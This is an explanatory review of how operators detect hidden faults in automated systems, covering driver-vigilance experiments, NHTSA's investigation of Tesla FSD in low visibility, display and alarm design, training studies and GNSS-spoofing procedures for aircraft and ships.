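Drivers have a harder time noticing a hazard that the car has missed, because the car continues smoothly. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. The participants' detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

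This kind of task was demanding. In the team's later experiment, 60 drivers had to press a button whenever a parked car stuck out into their lane. Parked cars emerged from fog every two or four seconds, and each was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out, by 38 cm. Detection got worse mainly after the first ten minutes, and it was worse when parked cars appeared more often. This suggests overload contributed to the decline, though boredom could still matter on an ordinary motorway, where a driver may see no hazard for hours.

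Neither experiment gives a realistic miss rate for ordinary driving, because real hazards are rarer but usually visible for longer. The fog in the later experiment also limited visibility to about 53 m at 60 mph. Emergency braking from that speed takes about 45 m, so a driver would have had roughly 0.3 seconds to react. In such conditions, the safe response is for the car to slow down long before anyone sees a hazard.

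Researchers disagree about how much looking away from the road matters. In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, Schwarz and Gaspar studied drivers who were doing a distracting task when the automation silently failed. The three who took longest to look up could not take control before hitting the hazard. But in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) found that how long people had looked away did not affect how well or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard once they saw the road.

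The two results are compatible. Glaser and colleagues asked people to press a button when they detected a hazard in front of them, so the test began when the road scene appeared. In the other experiment, drivers first had to look up. A long glance away may therefore cause a crash because the driver sees the hazard too late, even if it does little harm to perception afterwards.

Victor and colleagues showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) that keeping drivers' eyes on the road solves only part of the problem. On a test track, people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers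 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers attribute these crashes to wrong expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not realize in time that they had to act. This fits the braking calculation above, since half an hour of good performance by the car gives a driver a reason to wait for it to respond. A few may also have judged that hitting a garbage bag was safer than swerving, which would be a reasonable decision rather than a failure of supervision.

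Complacency cannot explain this result, because these drivers were already checking the best independent reference available. They underestimated the chance that the car had not detected what they could see.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it at all times. It now relies on cameras alone. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla began to stop using radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. NHTSA is investigating whether this software, a form of integrity monitoring, works.

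NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

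In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In both situations, a tracker has little or nothing to compare with its predictions. The remaining protection is a check on the cameras themselves, which also failed or came too late.

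Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In 2025, Tesla said that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the degradation software or which cars had it.

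NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realized that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they needed to intervene. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is watching the road, as instructed, could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen.

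Tesla may have had a reason to make the alert less intrusive, since drivers who are warned too often get annoyed and learn to ignore the warnings, as pilots did with terrain warnings. In its letter, the regulator asks for the evidence needed to judge this, including the software's counts of correct, false and missed detections, and any tests of how drivers responded to the change. It also asks for documents behind an internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

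*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports on a separate investigation into traffic violations. Tesla says the driver is responsible. It has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Many drivers in accidents said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically.

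Telling drivers they are responsible is necessary, but the test-track results suggest it would not prevent every crash. Tesla's public statements also weaken the message. The letter to Tesla quotes a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these posts has less reason to take over when the view deteriorates.

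Musk has also argued that removing radar made the cars safer, because radar and cameras can disagree and the software may be unable to determine which is right. The earlier example of GNSS and inertial drift showed that this is a real difficulty. But removing one sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the other's errors. If the cameras miss a stopped vehicle in glare, the driver is the only independent check, and the same glare may impair the driver's view.

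A failure rate for FSD's degradation software cannot be calculated from nine crashes alone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage figures, which would help show how common such crashes are. The agency also suspects that crashes went unreported for part of the period, because limitations in its data kept Tesla from identifying them consistently.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes the investigation as still open. The article appeared after a Tesla hit a parked police car in California that October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. By early December there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the visibility investigation or that Tesla had issued a recall because of it.

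## Which displays and alarms make hidden faults visible?

A display can reveal a hidden fault by comparing the combined estimate with something the fault has not affected. In experiments, people diagnosed sensor faults best when the display showed how separate readings should relate and there were enough sensors to check those relations. Displays of the system's confidence have had mixed results, and a system that has accepted false data can show high confidence in a wrong estimate. Alarms can alert operators who are looking elsewhere, but when faults are rare, most alarms from a sensitive detector are false.

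### Separate readings beside the combined value

The simplest option is to show each source next to the fused value. On the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, such a display would have shown three angle-of-attack readings, two of them frozen while the third changed with the aircraft's movements. Instead, the crew had the fault message "AOA3", which gave the result of the computers' vote but not the readings behind it. A message that sensor 3 differed from sensors 1 and 2 would have been almost as short and would not have implied that sensor 3 was faulty.

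Separate readings may be better for noticing a fault than for explaining it. In 2000, Burns compared power-plant displays that integrated related data to different degrees. People detected sensor failures fastest with a low level of integration, but diagnosis was fastest and most accurate with the most integrated display. That display arranged the data so that people could see which value did not fit, though it contained no more data than the others.

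Operators may not use a backup reading even when it is on the screen. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, discuss evidence that operators have difficulty switching from their usual instruments to a backup. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a working Loran-C receiver but treated it only as a backup. A display that showed the difference between the Loran-C position and the one they relied on, beside the ship's symbol, would have depended less on their habits. Such a display should also show which sources are independent.

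### Displays built around physical relations

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in the early 1990s, shows graphically how physical laws relate the sensor readings. In a tank with a surface area of 2 m², an inflow of 100 litres a minute and an outflow of 80 should raise the level by 1 cm a minute. The display might connect the net inflow to the rate of rise with a line that is horizontal when the two match and tilts when they don't. If the level reading falls by 1 cm a minute, the line tilts because 40 litres a minute are unaccounted for, and the operator can see that either the tank is leaking or at least one of the three sensors is wrong.

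Such a display draws everything from sensor data, so one bad sensor can distort the whole picture, and operators may go on trusting it. Reising and Sanderson's pasteurizer experiment (2004) suggests that this is a danger when the display has only the minimum set of sensors. Performance was best with an ecological display and the full set of sensors. With the minimum set, performance fell more steeply with the ecological display than with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and ended slightly lower, though that last difference could be due to chance.

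This is probably because software has to calculate the values that no sensor measures. In a case like the NRC's tank example, the line on an ecological display would stay horizontal whatever the fault.

Random noise seems to be less of a problem than a steady error. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some sensors of a simulated heating process. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster and with less oscillation around them. But noise varies around the true value, so people can average it out by eye, which they cannot do with a steady error. The experiment measured how well people controlled the process, not whether they could identify a faulty sensor.

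An experiment at Delft University of Technology came closer to sensor fusion, because two parts of the same screen used different sources of position data. Sixteen volunteers, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated air traffic while software proposed instructions for individual aircraft. The screen showed each aircraft at its radar position. The software used the positions broadcast by the aircraft to calculate which headings and speeds would cause a conflict, and drew these as zones on a diagram. In some runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position.

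Half of the volunteers could click on a zone to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. In complex traffic, this group correctly diagnosed the fault more often. However, finding the fault did not reliably lead people to reject the faulty advice. Volunteers in both groups often accepted instructions based on the false position, partly because accepting an instruction was a quick way to gain manual control of the aircraft.

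### Residuals and trends

A display could also plot the filter's total correction to the inertial position. In the earlier Kalman filter example, this would appear as a steadily rising line, which would counter the camouflage that Bainbridge described. Plotting the residuals would have been less useful there, because nobody could have picked out the slow GNSS error by eye from their normal scatter.

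The line would not show which source was drifting. A plot of the difference between the radar and chart distances to a headland would be more informative. An officer who saw a single difference of 58 m might blame a slightly inaccurate chart, but a steadily growing difference would make that explanation unlikely because a chart error would stay the same.

These residual plots take skill to read. Few officers know how much a trace fluctuates when there is no fault, and they may learn to ignore one that fluctuates all day. A shaded band for the normal range would help, but the argument for showing residuals to operators still rests more on mathematics than on experiments.

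If a car projects its planned path onto the windscreen, the driver can compare the plan with the road. A driver who sees the path run straight through a stopped lorry can recognise the problem before the car should have started to brake. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), which concerns interfaces meant to help drivers anticipate silent failures, cites work by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) on this kind of projection. In the earlier braking example, a driver who waited for the car to brake could hesitate for only 1.4 seconds. Noticing the faulty plan one second before the braking point, or 28 m earlier at 100 km/h, would increase that to 2.4 seconds.

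### Confidence figures

An operator who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time cannot tell which outputs to doubt. A confidence figure for each output could solve this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The researchers told 15 pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and gave the other 15 a continuously updated display of its confidence.

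The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Reversing can be vital, because tail ice may require nearly the opposite response from wing ice.

The display also had a drawback. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was a common strategy among these pilots, even though some of that advice was correct, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024).

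Tatasciore and her co-authors found no overall benefit from confidence labels in their own experiment. 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students saw the advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. They rejected 64% of the wrong advice when it was labelled highly confident and 74% when it was labelled somewhat confident. But they also accepted less of the correct advice when it was labelled somewhat confident, 87% instead of 91%. Overall, they were no more accurate than students without the labels.

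Students may have had little to gain from the confidence labels. They chose correctly on about 83% of practice missions without the aid. So someone who followed all the highly confident advice and ignored the rest would have been right on about 86.5% of missions, and the students with labels already managed about 85%. Confidence labels should be more useful to an operator who can check the doubtful cases against an independent reference.

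In the same experiment, showing students in more detail how the aid had reached its advice did improve their accuracy. They accepted about 91% of the correct advice with the detailed display and 86% without it, and they decided faster with it. The share of wrong advice they rejected matters more for hidden faults, but it was almost the same, at 73% with the detailed display and 72% without it.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence figures when 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid recommended which way to turn and was right in 75% of cases. Students who saw a confidence figure followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures may have been too similar to be useful, since they ranged only from 65%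 to 80%, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from 59% in the hardest encounters to 100% in the easiest.

Confidence figures also take effort to interpret. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a paper on automated cars and pedestrians, cites research suggesting that information about uncertainty can increase workload, and interviews in which drivers were sharply divided over it. A machine can also signal uncertainty without a number, for example by slowing down or pausing, as researchers have tried with robots. In a car, slowing down also gives the driver more time.

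### High confidence in false data

In both student experiments, the confidence rating was lower when the aid was more likely to be wrong. A hidden fault can make an aid wrong without lowering its confidence rating. The Kalman filter in the earlier example calculates its uncertainty from the noise its designers expect, not from the measurements, so its uncertainty stayed at 1.6 m while the error in the displayed position grew to 118 m. A confidence figure that also used the residuals would hardly have changed either.

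A system usually calculates its confidence on the assumption that the sensors are working as the designers expected. If that confidence is C, the chance that the data are false is p, and false data always produce a wrong estimate, then the real chance that the estimate is right is C(1 − p). If C is 99% and one watch in 10,000 has false data, the correction is negligible. In an area of interference where one watch in ten has false position data, the figure should be about 89%. The system cannot estimate p from false signals that look normal, so it needs information from elsewhere, such as a warning from other ships or a comparison with radar.

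An attacker who understands how a system calculates its confidence can also choose false data that keep that confidence high. In cars, a lorry that the cameras missed in glare may not appear on the screen at all, so there is no object on it to mark as low-confidence.

### Announcing fallbacks and lost spares

Systems can at least report the failures they have detected. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* signaled its switch to dead reckoning with a one-second chirp and two small letters. Anyone who misses a short sound or comes on watch later needs a lasting, obvious sign, such as a circle around the ship's symbol that grows until the receiver has satellites again. If the circle had grown at half a nautical mile an hour, the ship's average drift, its radius would have been about 17 miles by the time of the grounding, and it would have reached the shoal. The circle would not reveal spoofing,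 because the receiver would still appear to have a good position.

When a spare sensor fails, the estimate is still correct and the crew may not need to act immediately, so an alarm during the flight or watch would mostly be a distraction. The check before departure and the handover between watches are better times to report the failure. The message should also explain the consequence, since "One more failure will disable stall protection" is more useful to a pilot than the name of a failed part. The pilots of the Malaysia Airlines 777 had received no message about the first failed accelerometer.

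A list of lost spares can grow too long to be useful. An aircraft with 300 redundant parts, each failing on average once in 30,000 flight hours, will lose one about every 100 hours. If the airline takes 500 flight hours to repair each part, the list will usually contain about five items, and crews may stop reading it. Listing the parts with the smallest remaining margin first would help, as would faster repairs. The evidence for announcing lost spares comes mainly from accidents, not experiments, so it is unclear how much such a list would help crews.

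### How many alarms are false?

The designers of an alarm have to choose how large a disagreement should set it off. Suppose that a ship's system compares the GNSS position with radar once per watch and divides the difference by its normal standard deviation. On healthy watches the results follow a bell curve centred on 0. On one watch in 10,000, a hidden fault moves the centre to 4. The alarm sounds if the result is above the threshold. A million watches would include 100 with a fault:

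| Alarm threshold | Faults detected | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 2 | about 22,700 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 84 | 16 | about 1,350 | 6% |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | about 32 | 61% |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off on about one healthy watch in 740, yet roughly 16 out of 17 alarms are false. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but cause more missed faults. Better sensors would improve this trade-off by separating the two bell curves further.

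An officer who stands two watches a day would hear this alarm about once a year. But a bridge has many alarms, and with 50 like this one, the officer would hear one about every week. If those 50 alarms had a threshold of 2, the officer would hear more than one per watch. Real systems also make comparisons much more often than once per watch, so they need a higher threshold or a rule that the disagreement must last for some time.

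An alarm that is usually false can still be worth checking. If a radar check takes two minutes, officers would spend about 34 minutes on checks for each real fault that the alarm detects at a threshold of 3. That is very little work to prevent a grounding. But people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have been true. Some ignore nearly all alarms from a system that is usually wrong, or switch them off, as the pilots did with their terrain warnings.

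### Alarms graded by likelihood

Grading the alarms can keep the most serious ones credible. In the example above, the system could give a red alarm for results above 4 and an amber warning for results between 3 and 4. Red alarms would be true 61% of the time and amber warnings about 2.5%. Together they would still detect 84 of the 100 faults. The crew could slow the ship at once for a red alarm and check the radar first for an amber warning.

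The evidence on graded alarms is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms produced better results than alarms that were only on or off. People did best when they could also check the graded alarms against other data. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe work by Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid that gave graded ratings of its certainty did not improve their use of its advice.

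In a later experiment at the Technische Universität Berlin, sixty students in a simulated chemical plant ordered supplies while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. Only two designs helped people distinguish faulty containers from good ones better than a sensitive on/off alarm did: an alarm with four levels and an on/off alarm with a higher threshold. The alarm with the higher threshold missed more faulty containers by itself, but the people using it missed the fewest overall. They probably acted on it more consistently because it was right more often.

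When operators cannot check an alarm, a higher threshold may therefore be safer than it looks. But faults on a ship or aircraft are far rarer than in Berlin, where 30% of the containers were faulty. A crew with radar can also check a doubtful warning, which strengthens the case for keeping an amber level.

### Raw data without the overload

Showing every source, residual and lost backup at once could make faults harder to find. Gertman warns that people who have to combine raw data mentally may do so very differently from one another. A prominent indication can also draw attention away from a second problem. Gertman gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in 1972, whose crew concentrated on a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending.

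Letting operators choose when to see the detail would reduce the clutter. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with another version of the vehicle-selection task. Students chose the detailed display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. They did not choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more money, and they were no more accurate with the choice than with a fixed display.

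Opening the detailed display only when the task seems hard is a serious weakness in detecting hidden faults, because these faults tend to make the situation look normal. An officer who works this way has no reason to open the display on a quiet watch, when the ship's symbol is on its planned track.

Showing the separate readings automatically when independent sources disagree is a better answer to the overload objection, because the screen stays simple the rest of the time. On the *Royal Majesty*, a display set to show them when the GPS and Loran-C positions were a mile apart would have done so about two hours after the ship began to drift, more than a day before the grounding. But this design has the same false-alarm trade-off as any other alarm, and it will not react to a fault that affects both sources equally. Operators therefore still need a way to open the separate readings themselves,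 and a small permanent label should show which sources are in use.

Future ship displays may adapt to the operator as well as to the data. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, describes an interface whose inputs include the navigation mode, sensor confidence, visibility, traffic and indicators of the operator's workload. It also cautions that more transparency does not always lead people to trust a system as much as it deserves. An adaptive display could hide minor details while an officer is busy, but it should still show any disagreement between independent sources, since a busy officer is less likely to notice one unaided.

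## Can training and procedures make operators better at catching hidden faults?

People who experience automation failures in training check more and miss fewer failures of the same kind, at least for the next hour or so. But in the best-documented experiment, most people trained this way still followed a wrong diagnosis. Official procedures for GPS interference include good independent checks, such as radar distances and ground beacons. However, these procedures are based on reasoning and in-service reports, not on trials showing that crews who follow them catch more false positions.

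### Knowing, checking and coping

Training can teach operators that hidden faults occur, to check an independent reference even when nothing looks wrong, and to continue safely once they no longer trust the display. Success at one of these does not guarantee the others. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* knew what the letters "DR" meant but did not look for them. The air ambulance crew in New Mexico knew that GPS had failed but still had to find a safe way to the airport.

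Knowledge is the easiest of the three to provide, and it helps most when it is about a specific place and time. The US military and the FAA routinely run planned jamming and spoofing tests, according to the Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026). A pilot who has read a notice about such a test has good reason to take a single odd reading seriously. A general warning that automation can fail seems to help much less.

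### Experiencing failures in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failures. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

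In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had received only the warning failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The students who had experienced misses had also looked up about a third more information during quiet periods.

By the aid's second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, and 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice it. The first group had apparently learned from one miss during the test what the second had learned in training. Such training is therefore valuable mainly because it lets operators first experience a miss when it can do no harm. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough.

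The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. Students who rejected the diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%. But more checking would not have been enough for about one in five of those who followed it, because they had already looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

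Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had experienced these checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But they did not check more when the aid reported no fault. The demonstrated gain was in checking, which probably reduces the risk of following a wrong diagnosis but does not remove it.

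People seem to become suspicious of the function that failed rather than the whole system. INTERTANKO recommends regular GNSS failure drills for ships, but its examples start with a signal that is lost or has failed. Such drills may teach officers to cope with losing the signal without making them more suspicious of a position that looks normal. To practise catching a hidden fault, officers would need to see a plausible position that is half a mile wrong, without being told about the error. This is safest in a simulator.

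Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are compatible with this, because practice with an aid that always works only confirms that it can be trusted, and training reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

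### Giving people part of the work

Operators may also stay alert if they regularly do the automated task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, some participants monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. Before that, all groups had detected few automation failures. Afterwards, the participants who had taken over detected significantly more than those whose engine monitoring had stayed automated.

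The equivalent on a ship would be to fix the position by radar or visual bearings for a while. The hourly plotting on the *Royal Majesty* did not count, because the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

Software can also require the operator to contribute to each decision. Kerstholt and Passenier tested this with 30 maritime students in *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000). One tool gave advice only after the students entered the symptoms of a fault. The other gave the same correct advice automatically, but the students who used it took more wrong actions. When the students later worked without the tools, the two groups performed equally well, although those who had entered symptoms solved problems in a more structured way.

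The benefit therefore came mainly from using the interactive tool, not from any lasting skill. A chart display could work similarly by requiring the officer to enter a radar distance at intervals and then showing how well it fits the GNSS position.

### Practising for surprise

Pilots can pass a predictable test without learning to recognise the same problem when it surprises them. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that unpredictable, varied practice helps. In one such experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator. Half knew what to expect and repeated each failure several times, while the others faced a changing mix with little warning.

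The pilots whose practice was unpredictable took longer to identify the failures during training. But in a surprise test that combined both failures, nine of these ten landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group.

The same pilots also faced a sensor fault that neither group had practised. After take-off, the indicated airspeed fell below the true speed by another knot every second. Pilots in both groups who identified the fault took about two minutes on average, with no significant difference. Varied practice helped pilots apply what they had practised, but there was no clear sign that it made them better at catching an unfamiliar sensor fault.

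Landman and her co-authors tested a procedure for the next stage, when the pilot knows something is wrong. Twelve airline pilots learned four steps: calm down, observe the basic flight readings and call them out, outline the problem, and lead by making and carrying out a plan. Another twelve did not. The test flights included a false stall warning and an unreliable airspeed indicator.

Pilots who had learned the procedure made better decisions, but their immediate responses were worse, and they sometimes used it at the wrong moment. Other researchers then tested a shorter version that puts flying the aircraft first. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports that it had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort among 25 airline pilots. The case for teaching such procedures is therefore still weak.

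None of these experiments shows that the gains last for weeks or months. The students in the life-support experiment encountered their first missed fault roughly 70 minutes into the test, and the participants who had taken over engine monitoring had only 40 minutes left. The pilots took their surprise test soon after practising. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Gillen, who studied training for startled crews, also called for research over longer intervals. Airlines and shipping companies have little evidence on how often to repeat the training to maintain the gains.

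### An airliner near a spoofing area

Most of the official advice to pilots is in two documents from 2026. The FAA updated its guide to GNSS interference in March, according to the US business aviation association NBAA (2026). The guide is neither formal policy nor regulation, and its generic advice may not fit every aircraft (Beauchamp, *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*). *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin revised on 3 July by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is not mandatory either.

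Together, they recommend roughly these steps for an airliner:

1. Before departure, the airline finds out whether the route crosses an affected area and plans procedures that do not need GNSS. It also makes sure that the backup equipment works and does not itself rely on GNSS.
2. Near the area, the crew compares the displayed position with ground beacons and the GNSS time with another clock. It also watches the navigation system's own estimate of its position uncertainty.
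3. If the crew suspects spoofing, it follows the manufacturer's instructions and reports the problem to air traffic control in standard phrases. Controllers should be ready to give headings for as long as necessary.
4. The crew uses an approach based on ground equipment.
5. After leaving the area, the crew keeps checking, because the effects can persist.

AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists the cross-check, the ground-based approach and the persistent effects among the FAA's main points. The FAA also describes time shifts, position disagreements and false terrain warnings as signs of interference.

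The beacon check is the most informative of these. Suppose the map shows an aircraft 40 nautical miles from a beacon that measures distance, but the receiver reads 46. At 35,000 feet, the aircraft is 5.8 nautical miles up, so the straight-line distance should be √(40² + 5.8²), or 40.4 miles, and height accounts for less than half a mile of the difference. The crew should read the beacon directly, since the flight management system may already have rejected it.

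A rising uncertainty estimate is a good reason to check the position, but a low one does not prove that the position is right, because a spoofed receiver can report excellent accuracy. The clock check detects crude spoofing but not spoofing that leaves the time correct.

EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) encourages helicopter pilots to treat every integrity warning as real. This is sensible for a warning that the GNSS position is unreliable, since checking another source takes little effort. It would be a poor rule for terrain warnings at cruising height, because a false one can prompt a steep climb and, as EASA notes, takes priority over traffic alerts.

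### A ship with a doubtful position

INTERTANKO's 2025 guidance includes a bridge procedure that companies can adapt. Its main steps are:

1. During the watch, the officer lays the radar picture over the chart and compares the measured depth with the charted depth. The officer also compares the GNSS course and speed with the compass and the speed log, and calls the master if in any doubt.
2. If the GNSS position seems wrong, the officer switches the chart display to a source that does not use GNSS, such as dead reckoning corrected with radar or visual bearings.
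3. The officer informs the master, calls a lookout, checks the autopilot and removes other ships' AIS positions from the chart and radar.
4. Near the coast, the officer plots frequent radar and visual fixes. The officer also draws a line on the radar at the planned passing distance from a landmark, which shows whether the ship is drifting towards the shore.
5. The ship keeps well away from the nearest danger. If the crew cannot work out where the ship is in relation to hazards, it stops the ship, keeps the engine ready and plans a route to a safe anchorage.
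6. When GNSS returns, the crew checks it against manual fixes before using it again.

The procedure also lets the officer switch to another GNSS receiver or satellite system if that one is unaffected. This is risky unless the officer first checks the alternative against a source other than GNSS. *GNSS Denial* (Patraiko, 2025), written for the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, gives the safer rule of treating all satellite systems as a single source.

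Patraiko also advises the crew to consider slowing or stopping earlier, when there is any doubt, whereas INTERTANKO's instruction to stop applies when the crew cannot establish the ship's position relative to hazards. Suppose a ship has gone an hour without a trusted fix, in an unmeasured current of up to 2 knots. Dead reckoning puts it five miles from a shoal, but the true distance could be three. With the current behind it, the ship could reach the shoal in 13 minutes at 12 knots through the water, or in 22 minutes at 6 knots.

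Slowing down does not double the time, because the current still carries the ship at the same speed. Even a stopped ship would drift those three miles in an hour and a half, so the ready engine and the anchorage matter. The crew gains most by slowing down early.

### Which checks are independent of GNSS?

Some of the recommended checks use GNSS in ways that are easy to overlook.

| Check | Does the reference depend on GNSS? | Main weakness |
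|---|---|---|
| Radar distance to a charted landmark | No | The officer may pick the wrong landmark |
| Radar picture over the chart | No, though GNSS decides where the picture appears | It needs a recognisable coast within range |
| Visual or radar bearing | Slightly, if GNSS data correct the gyrocompass | The compass may be off by about a degree |
| Depth | No | Many places have the same depth |
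| Dead reckoning | Only if it starts from a GNSS position | Unmeasured currents add up |
| Distance or direction from a ground beacon | No, if the crew reads it directly | The beacon must be in range and working |
| Air traffic control radar | No, unless the controller is using the aircraft's broadcast position | Coverage is limited |
| Second GNSS receiver or satellite system | Yes | It can receive the same false signals |
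| AIS positions of nearby ships | Yes | Those ships may be spoofed too |

Laying the radar picture over the chart works because a false position moves the radar coastline away from the charted one. The officer can see the mismatch along a whole stretch of coast without calculating anything.

The gyrocompass's use of GNSS weakens this kind of check only slightly. If GNSS gave the gyrocompass a false speed of zero while the ship was heading north at 12 knots at a latitude of 50 degrees, the compass would be wrong by about 1.2 degrees. That would move a bearing line by only about 150 m at a distance of four miles.

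Comparing the GNSS course with the compass heading is a weaker check than it looks. A 2-knot current across the path of a ship making 12 knots through the water produces a difference of about 9 degrees. An officer who expects differences of that size could easily miss the 3-degree difference that an attacker needs to push a ship off its track.

### Time, practice and working beacons

Every added check takes time from other work. If a radar fix takes two minutes, one every 15 minutes uses 13% of an officer's watch. At 12 knots the ship covers three miles between fixes, which is too far in narrow waters. A fix every five minutes would cut the distance to one mile but take up 40% of the watch. Near the coast, checking a radar picture laid over the chart, or a line on the radar, is more practical because it takes only a glance.

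Operators may also neglect checks when other tasks are more pressing. *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* reports that participants generally neglected monitoring in an experiment with four simulated ship subsystems. In Kerstholt and Passenier's first experiment, with 39 maritime students, participants took longer to solve problems when there were false alarms. They also tended to deal with faults one at a time. This could seriously hinder operators during spoofing, which can look like several separate faults.

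Long procedures add to the problem. INTERTANKO recommends a clear, one-page procedure for the bridge, but its template fills two pages and includes more than 20 actions after detection. Nobody seems to have tested how many of these actions a tired officer completes, or in what order. INTERTANKO also recommends putting more people on the bridge, which would help if the ship has them available. EASA revised its bulletin after analysing incidents, but such analysis can only show what goes wrong, not whether the new advice works. A radar distance will certainly expose many false positions if somebody takes it, so it is mainly the crew's behaviour that remains untested.

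Real faults are usually too rare to maintain the habit of checking. If a hidden fault occurs on one watch in 10,000 and an officer stands 400 watches a year, the officer will meet one about every 25 years. Simulators can give operators more faults to practice on, but EASA's bulletin asks airlines to cover jamming and spoofing in recurrent ground training, which may not include practice with false data. Without that practice, the training resembles the warning given to one group of students, 80% of whom were still unprepared for their first missed fault.

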